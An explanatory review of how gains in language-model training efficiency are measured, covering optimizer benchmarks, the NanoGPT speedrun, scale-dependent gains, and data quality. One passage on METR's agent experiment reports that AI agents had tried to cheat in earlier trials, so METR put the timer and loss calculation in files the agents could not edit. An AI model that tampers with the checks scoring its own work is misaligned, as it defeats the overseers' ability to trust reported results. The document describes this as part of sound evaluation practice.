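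Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They did this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of text, and searched only the most sensitive settings for six more. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted good settings from the results on smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

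To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a scaling law to AdamW's loss at each model size, as a function of training tokens instead of compute. They then divided the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss by the number the other optimizer used. This is a compute-equivalent gain at a fixed model size. It leaves out the extra arithmetic of the matrix methods, which an efficient implementation can keep below 10% per step.

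No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the gain no longer showed up in ability tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% over ten tests and the Muon model 67.0%. Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their original claim of a 1.4 times speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

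The best optimizer also depended on how much text the models were trained on. Muon performed best at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Developers may use more than 50 times that ratio, so a comparison at one ratio can lead them to choose the wrong optimizer for their planned run.

Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 of their runs and extrapolated far beyond their data to 7 billion parameters, where Muon came out slightly worse than AdamW. Not all gains shrink with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers grows with it. But a 1.3-fold speed-up in a small model is clearly not enough to show that an optimizer gives the same speed-up in a large one.

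The organisers of AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods, argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that progress had stalled because the field had no convincing standard way to compare such methods. Entrants could change how the program updates parameters, chooses examples and sets the batch size, but not the network itself. Each entry had to reach preset targets on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation, on identical machines. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams.

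In the main contest, each team had to submit one range of tuning settings for every task, and the organisers drew five combinations from it. They recorded the fastest of the five, repeated the process five times with new seeds, and used the median, so every entry had the same opportunity to benefit from luck. The winner, a matrix method called Distributed Shampoo, took about 28% less time on average than the tuned baseline. In a second contest, where any tuning counted towards the measured time, the winner took about 8% less time than its baseline.

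Repeating the runs mattered on one image task, where the baseline and Distributed Shampoo each reached the target at least once in five attempts but narrowly missed it too often to be scored as successful. With only one attempt each, either could have appeared to succeed where the other failed.

The 28% figure is sensitive to such failures because the organisers had to assign a time to runs that never reached the target. They used the time limit, which understates how slow unreliable methods are. One entry came third in average speed-up although it had valid results on only half the tasks. The official ranking was stricter and rewarded methods that were reliably fast across tasks. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight chips each, so few research groups could afford to test a new idea in this way. The tasks did not include next-token prediction, which large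 language models train on.

### Why another group's code can change the answer

Researchers always test a particular piece of code, not the idea behind it. The AlgoPerf organisers accepted entries in either of two common programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and spent much of their effort making the two equivalent. The frameworks had different default starting values for the parameters and calculated one common function differently. The PyTorch version of an LSTM ran twice as fast because it used code written specially for the chip. Without modern features and good practice, the speed gap between the frameworks could reach 60%, which is more than the winning entry's advantage. The organisers reduced most of these gaps to within 12%.

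A detail of the data can affect a comparison as much as the speed of the code. The optimizer Sophia had a claimed twofold speed-up over an AdamW baseline whose learning rate was properly tuned. But the training program did not fully shuffle the text, and Wen and colleagues found that this greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With fully shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters.

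Even careful experiments can disagree. Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers at about the same time as Wen's group and found that two methods that smooth out noisy adjustments did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per adjustment, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier adjustments, so smoothing helps more. In larger models the batch sizes were closer, but Semenov's group used lower learning rates. This explanation is plausible but preliminary, since it comes from one of the two groups that disagree. If it is right, the rankings depend on the training conditions as well as the optimizers, and both could be correct for the conditions tested.

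### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, has tested training procedures continuously since May 2024. Contributors train a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a dataset of web text. Every run uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest wins. By April 2026 the record had fallen in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under 2, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

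The rules fix the data, the hardware and the target. Contributors publish their code, so each record becomes the starting point for the next, and a poorly optimized baseline is soon improved because dozens of people are looking for savings. To account for differences between machines, the old and new code can be timed on the same machine. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contributor who ran the same code got 86.74 seconds, and 86.22 with a new change. The change would have looked slower than the official record, but it saved 0.52 seconds on the contributor's machine. The maintainer subtracted that saving from the official record to get 85.58 seconds.

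Much of the total speed-up did not come from new ideas. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, with help from an AI model, by the source of their main idea. Imported techniques accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition for 1.6, which multiply to roughly the 31-fold speed-up at the time. Most of the early gain came from updating an old recipe. Records are also measured in time, so the speed-up includes faster code that does not reduce the number of operations. One record cut the time by 30% mainly by adopting a newly released attention library.

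The list of records contains only successes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only a new form of attention worked. We therefore can't learn from the records how often a plausible idea succeeds, or how many attempts it takes to produce a small gain.

Even a tightly controlled test can miss a real effect if the code doesn't apply the change being tested. For months, the compiled program silently ignored a setting for the size of the attention window, until an AI system found the error. Anyone who had changed that setting during those months would have measured no effect, even if the change would have helped.

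A record at 124 million parameters also doesn't prove much about large models. Muon was introduced in the speedrun's third record, and the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it or a variant. That suggests they found it useful, but it doesn't show how much it saved them. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up that fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, so the original gain may not have survived in the larger models.

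### AI agents in the speedrun

In July 2026, METR used the competition to test whether AI agents, which are models that can write code and run experiments by themselves, could improve a training procedure without human help. Six models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments, with continuous access to 32 H100 chips.

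Because the agents had tried to cheat in earlier trials, METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files they could not edit. METR also set aside some runs that started from a much older record, because the models appeared to know later records and so could have been remembering better procedures rather than discovering them. One model had said it would apply known speedrun improvements. No model showed knowledge of anything after record 78.

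METR asked the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, but they could still choose from many candidates, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. So METR did more than 40 new runs of every version that the agents reported as an improvement. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. GPT-5.5's real improvement was about 1%, and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5%.

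A gain can survive reruns and still be of little use elsewhere. One change by GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the speedrun, but it relies on knowing the exact target loss in advance. The competition's maintainer rejected it as brittle. He judged that about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth adopting, which leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.5% and 0.9%. The best of these changes included faster data loading and a better division of time between the stages of training.

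METR expressed the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR estimated that a 1% improvement by humans costs about $2,500, based on the interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. The resulting horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5, $3,300 for Opus 4.8, and zero for the two models whose gains were noise.

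These dollar figures are much less certain than the speed-ups. If a 1% improvement costs a human $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The study also covers only agents working alone, although researchers more often use AI as an assistant. The models tested were not the newest at the time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 among the models METR had not tested.

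## Do gains found in small training runs hold in large ones?

Researchers test most new procedures on small models, and developers then use the successful ones in models that can be thousands of times larger. Some gains shrink at larger scale, as Muon's advantage over AdamW did, while others stay the same or grow. Which of these happens depends on how quickly each procedure's loss falls as compute increases.

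### Parallel and diverging curves

A power law for the reducible loss is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent determines its steepness. If two procedures have the same exponent, their lines are parallel, and the old procedure needs the same multiple of the new one's compute to match it at every scale. A careful measurement of that multiple on small models therefore holds for large ones too.

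If the exponents differ, the lines diverge and the gain changes with compute. Suppose that two procedures tie at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the old one has an exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.11. If the old procedure uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f, where

(C/10¹⁸)^(−0.10) = (C/(f · 10¹⁸))^(−0.11)

Solving for f gives

f = (C/10¹⁸)^(1 − 0.10/0.11) ≈ (C/10¹⁸)^0.091

| Old procedure's compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
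|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.53 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.5 |

A researcher who compared the two procedures at 10¹⁵ FLOP would conclude that the new one needs almost twice as much compute, and would probably abandon it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the new procedure would save more than two thirds of the compute. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found such changes in rank, with the best architecture at one scale not always the best at another.

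The difference in slope is hard to see in a short series of runs. In the example, the two procedures tie at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP the new one's reducible loss is only 2.3% lower. But a researcher has to estimate the difference in slope accurately to predict the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The gain at a given C also depends on whether C is the old procedure's compute or the new one's. The table uses the old procedure's compute, as in the earlier definition of the gain. If C is the new procedure's compute, the exponent in the formula for f becomes 0.10, and the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is 4.0.

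### What small components add

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements to language models depend on scale. They began with ablations, experiments that revert one component and measure how much efficiency is lost. They ran these on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and tried at least three learning rates for each version.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
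|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (a function applied inside each layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer's main calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |

These gains are modest. Gundlach and colleagues also found that inventors usually estimated such gains to be much larger than other groups did, which fits the tuning problems described earlier.

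The gains also shrank when the changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, word-order encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the change from the LSTM to the Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured joint gain was 7.9.

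They attribute this to how well the parts of a procedure suit one another. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Reverting one component of a modern procedure can therefore reduce performance by more than the component improved it when it was new, and multiplying several such results exaggerates the total gain.

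The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The joint gains above come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55, but the 5.9 is even further below the predicted 21.7.

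### The LSTM and the Transformer

To see whether gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to about 20 million, all on the same web text with the same tokenizer. For each architecture, they measured how the best learning rate changes with model size and used the result to set the rate for every run. They fitted a power law for the reducible loss, a · C^(−b), to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

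| Procedure | Exponent b | Coefficient a |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two Transformers' lines are almost parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer components as scale-invariant. That is reasonable over the measured range, but if the 0.004 difference in slope is real, the modern Transformer's advantage would nearly double over six orders of magnitude of compute.

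The LSTM's line is much flatter. Setting its fitted loss equal to the modern Transformer's gives a gain of roughly

f = 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.388

where C is now the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. It is 15 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 37 at 10¹⁷ and more than 3,000 at 10²².

This result went against a common view that architecture shifts the line without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues, for example, had found no difference in slope between the LSTM and a related design, the Recurrent Highway Network. But Droppo and Elibol had found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modeling speech. These findings are compatible because the Recurrent Highway Network is much more similar to an LSTM than a Transformer is.

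### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change in the study is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule for dividing compute to the Chinchilla rule. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching without training any models. They assumed that the formula from the Chinchilla paper correctly predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

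L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They then converted Kaplan's advice into the same units:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Its predicted reducible loss is 0.43, nearly 90% of which comes from the data term. A model with 6 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens would reach the same loss with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, a gain of a little over 7 times in compute. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute.

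| Compute spent under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

As compute increases, the gain first shrinks and then grows. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules lead to almost the same model, so a comparison at that scale would have shown no meaningful difference between them.

Kaplan's rule is itself a small-scale result that failed in larger models. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's group got the wrong exponents because they used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and gave runs of every length the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

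### The total, and how far to trust it

The current version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. An earlier study of published models estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same years. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, together contribute a factor of about 1,270, which is 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

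The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930, and its figures are still used. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, attributes 91% of the gains up to 2025 to scale-dependent changes. An essay that Forethought published in August 2026 cites the first version's total for 2025, which was 21,400, and its estimate that the gain would have been only 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

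The total of 3,360 can be reproduced from the fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues put the compute of leading models at 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025 and assume growth of about fourfold a year, which implies roughly 10²² FLOP in 2023. According to the curves, an LSTM would need nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a modern Transformer trained with the 2023 amount. Chinchilla's rule does not add to this ratio, because the Transformers in the experiments already had plenty of text for their size. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula in the previous section to decide how much of the ratio to attribute to the rule, so an error in the formula would change how the ratio is divided between the two changes but not the total.

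The weak point is how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments. Their largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, calculated from six operations per parameter per token and their 40 tokens per parameter. The estimate for 2023 extends the Transformer's curve by almost five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by more than eight, to a training run that nobody has attempted with an LSTM.

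Over such distances, a small change in slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

A 25% error is quite possible. It amounts to an error of 0.0065 in an exponent, and Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found Transformer exponents ranging from 0.092 to 0.106. The statistical error in Gundlach's fits is at most 0.001, but that accounts only for the scatter of points around the line, not for the possibility that better settings would have changed the line.

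That possibility is greater for the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They checked that a two-layer version was worse than their single-layer LSTM at every size. But they also limited the LSTM's training so that each correction took account of only 32 tokens of text, which may have held it back. On the other hand, every model read only 128 tokens at a time, which may have favoured the LSTM, because Kaplan's group had found that Transformers outperform LSTMs partly by making better use of long texts.

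The study also includes no experiments on training data or post-training, two large parts of recent progress. The 88% is therefore a share of only the pretraining changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and we can infer little from it about progress as a whole.

Even so, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is probably much larger in large models than in small ones, although nobody can say with confidence whether it is a factor of a few hundred or tens of thousands. The gap between the two architectures widened within the measured range, so this conclusion does not rest on extrapolation alone. The low estimate of 485 is still far more than the factor of 1.33 to 2.7 from all four newer components together.

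### Why the growth rate depends on the reference procedure

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to measure how fast procedures are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts every year, using the same procedure but about four times as much compute each time, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. (The exponents in the table above imply slightly more, roughly 75%.) Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, the gain stays at 2.

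Both calculations are right. The LSTM falls further behind each year because the models get larger, even though the developer has discovered nothing new. A steady annual rate of algorithmic progress could therefore partly reflect growing compute. The Transformer still contributed substantially, since the extra compute would have achieved far less in an LSTM. But a rate measured against an old procedure doesn't show how quickly researchers are now improving on the current one.

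The zero rests on an assumption that is probably wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 for the mixture of experts from earlier studies, and said they were uncertain how it behaved at scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured how the gain changes with scale in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, after working out good learning rates, batch sizes and ways to divide compute between model size and training text for both mixture-of-experts and dense models. The advantage over dense models grew with compute as a power law, and was larger when the model used a smaller fraction of its experts on each token.

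Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained such a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active on any token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss and did slightly better on ability tests, with about a seventh of the compute. However, a larger dense model trained on less text might have achieved similar results with less than seven times the compute.

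Forethought cites this result together with another study that estimates a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates of the advantage differ widely, but both studies find that it grows with compute. If they are right, the gain of the developer's models over dense Transformers would also grow somewhat with compute, again without any change of procedure.

The same difficulty affects estimates based on test scores. In their work on a general capability index, Ho and colleagues describe each generation of procedures by a line:

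capability = slope × log(compute) + intercept

Their main estimate assumes that better procedures raise the intercept, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. They acknowledge that progress could also make the slope steeper. The factor would then vary with compute or capability, a case they leave for future work.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent changes

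*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts individual improvements by whether they need large amounts of compute. A compute-independent change helps about equally at every scale, while a compute-dependent one has little effect on small models, or even harms them, but improves large ones. Based on published results, the paper classifies the Transformer (a gain of 20 to 50) and the mixture of experts (7 to 11) as compute-dependent.

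Their clearest contrast is between two smaller changes, multi-query attention and layer normalisation. Multi-query attention reduces the memory attention needs by having parallel parts of the calculation share information about earlier tokens that each would normally store separately. It helps small models little because they rarely run short of memory. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each input, already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it or close variants.

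Sanderson and colleagues tested these and other changes on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
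| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues cite the first two rows as support for their classification, since both changes hurt the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger one. But neither change showed a benefit at either size. The memory that multi-query attention saves is mainly useful for running the finished model, not for reducing the compute needed to train it.

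The rows for compute-independent changes are harder to explain, because a gain that is the same at every scale should not fall from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubles in size. If the decline continued, these changes would soon provide no gain, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs covered only a twelfth of the roughly 600,000 steps needed to fully train the full-size model.

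The published results for the larger model are also inconsistent. The version with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. By the study's definition, a version that gets below the baseline's final loss has a gain of at least 1, yet the reported gain is 0.96. The results for multi-query attention have the same problem to a lesser degree. The distinction between the two kinds of change is useful, but these experiments are weak evidence about which kind a given change is.

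Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, estimates in a post about the work, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. He acknowledges that the classification relied on the literature as well as on experiments, which at that stage covered a single model size.

He also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers may be able to find such changes by extrapolating from smaller experiments. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers have. Davidson's argument holds only if researchers can afford runs large enough to measure the slope of the curve they are extrapolating,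 and a more recent study suggests that they sometimes can.

### Measuring a slope and testing the forecast

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares eight designs trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The most successful design starts as a shallower network and grows deeper between half and four fifths of the way through training, when a block of trained layers is copied. It also has a "boundary operator", which normalises the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the first block.

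For each design, Chen and colleagues separately tuned the basic settings, the amount of text per parameter, the moment of growth and the way the learning rate changes with model size. They found both parallel and diverging curves:

| Design | Gain over a standard Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper network | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper network with boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
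| The same, with growth during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The growing design is a form of layer stacking, which brought no benefit after 24 hours of training in tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Chen's group used more compute and tuned the timing of the growth, which may explain the different result.

Each model had to be tuned separately. When Chen and colleagues trained the Transformer with the boundary operator using the standard Transformer's settings, its advantage in slope disappeared. Bad settings can hide a scale-dependent gain, and they could also create a false one by flattening the old procedure's curve. They may have affected the LSTM result in the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

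Chen and colleagues also tested their extrapolation. They repeated the series for the standard and growing designs on a second collection of text, then used the results to predict the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter growing model trained with eight times more compute than any run in the fit. The actual loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. This is a good result for the procedure, but the prediction was only fairly precise. If the reducible loss were 1.0 and the exponent 0.1, a difference of 0.03 would be worth about a third more compute.

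At that scale, Chen and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.8 over the standard Transformer, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. They trained only the growing design at the larger size, so the standard Transformer's result there is extrapolated. The projection of 2.7 is also for about 10,000 times the compute of their largest run. Their evidence is much better than a single comparison between small models, but the lines may not stay straight up to 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the gain grew from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰.

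The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched the estimated score of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests, with roughly 20 times less training compute. Chen and colleagues call this figure indicative, because the two models were trained on different data and the GPT-3 score came from a separate evaluation. Only the factor of 1.8 comes from comparing procedures on the same text.

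## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Scaling laws measure training data in tokens, and a token of spam counts the same as a token from a physics textbook. Two models can therefore train on the same number of tokens even if the quality of their text is very different. To isolate the effect of a training procedure, researchers have to hold the quality of the data fixed as well as the amount. This is easy in an experiment but much harder with published models, because developers kept improving their training data and usually disclosed little about it.

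In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the architecture and training procedure fixed and changed only the training text. In one series, every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, using 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. They scored the models on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers. A model trained on C4, a well-known web corpus, scored 34.2, while one trained on their best selection of web pages scored 41.0.

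### How developers improve text

Many public corpora come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and tested the steps that turn web pages into training text. Some of the gain came from improving a routine step, pulling the text out of a page's HTML. A better program for this raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 24.1.

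Filtering also helped. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell about 200,000 examples of good text from as many ordinary web pages, then kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples. The choice of examples made a large difference. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the good examples were Wikipedia articles and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a forum that explains things in simple terms. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful worked less well than the classifier, and human judgements of quality were little help.

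Developers can also change the mixture of sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to C4 raised a smaller model's score from 23.7 to 25.9. Adding them to the filtered web text lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9, so the effect of one change to the data depended on the others.

We can express some of these results as an equivalent change in compute. Li and colleagues trained models of one size on their own corpus and on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus. On those 22 tests, the model trained on 140 billion tokens of their corpus scored 44.1, while the one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to their corpus therefore raised the score more than doubling compute would have. Their corpus also gave a higher average across all 53 tests in the study, though only by 25.0 to 24.5.

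Their best-known figure is larger. Li's model of about 7 billion parameters scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. But Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size. By the Chinchilla formula, Llama 3 8B used about twice the compute needed to reach its predicted loss, and Li's model about 1.2 times. Correcting for this lowers the factor of 6.6 to roughly 4. Some of the remaining gain may come from differences between the two developers' training procedures.

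### Text written by other models

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which other models write. This text can focus on skills that web pages rarely cover. In distillation, it also passes on what a stronger model has learned.

This makes the teacher a confounder. Records of a model's training usually list its own compute and leave out its teacher's. Someone who didn't know that BERT had taught DistilBERT might credit the 33-fold saving to a new training procedure. Ho and colleagues caution that compute used for distillation and synthetic text may heavily influence the relationship they measured.

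In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls synthetic text and distillation the strongest argument that data is the main source of software progress. But he is not sure they explain enough of it, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but they can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks were behind most progress. The short gap is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that competitors caught up through data, because they can also learn procedures from published papers or rediscover them.

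### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that compared the effects of data and procedure. They chose one training recipe and one corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, all openly published, and trained every recipe on every corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, with later ones introducing newer optimizers, normalisation, activation functions and starting values. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

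A small invented example shows why crossing them helps. The numbers are test scores at equal compute.

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 40 | 48 |
| 2025 recipe | 43 | 51 |

The historical record includes only the 40 (old recipe, old corpus) and the 51 (new recipe, new corpus), because nobody in 2019 had the 2025 corpus and few people in 2025 would train with the 2019 recipe. Those two scores alone can't show how much of the 11-point gain came from the recipe and how much from the corpus. With the other two scores, 43 for the new recipe on the old corpus and 48 for the old recipe on the new corpus, we can see that the new recipe adds 3 points on either corpus, and the new corpus adds 8 points with either recipe. If the new recipe had scored 40 instead of 43 on the old corpus, it would help only on the new corpus, and a single number could not describe its effect.

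The real grid had 49 cells, all at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han fitted a formula that assigns a fixed number of points to each recipe and each corpus and adds them up. The formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that recipe and corpus improvements are mostly independent.

To measure savings in compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three random seeds per point. At every budget, they looked for the best way to split compute between model size and amount of text. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in corpora from 2019 to 2025 was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, and the change in recipes was worth a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data would account for about two thirds of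 the combined gain.

The two gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were fully independent, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. In terms of compute, then, either the gains overlap considerably or noise has inflated them, even though the scores in the grid were nearly additive. If scores rise slowly with compute in such small models, a shortfall of a point or two could correspond to a large factor in compute. The 12% that the formula leaves unexplained contains both noise and real interactions between recipes and corpora, which can't be separated with only one seed per cell.

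The factor for recipes is probably less reliable than the factor for data. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak learning rate, at five combinations of model size and amount of text, and used the published rate for OLMo 2. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at smaller compute budgets but fell behind at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The choice of tests also affects the ranking of corpora. The Pile, which includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist of ordinary English prose. Coding tests could well reverse that order. The experiment left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts, so it covers only some of the ways developers have improved their data.

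### Would larger models show the same split?

GPT-3 took about 30,000 times more compute than the largest runs in this experiment, and Patel and Han suggest that data quality may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts.

Strict filtering also leaves less training data. Li and colleagues' method reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, would have to go through that corpus about four times. A few passes may do little harm, but Patel and Han write that dozens of passes give worse results than a larger corpus of lower average quality.

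Better training procedures may matter more at large scale. Some changes in the newer recipes are meant to handle long texts or keep large runs stable, and models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly need them. Patel and Han think such research may have mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible.

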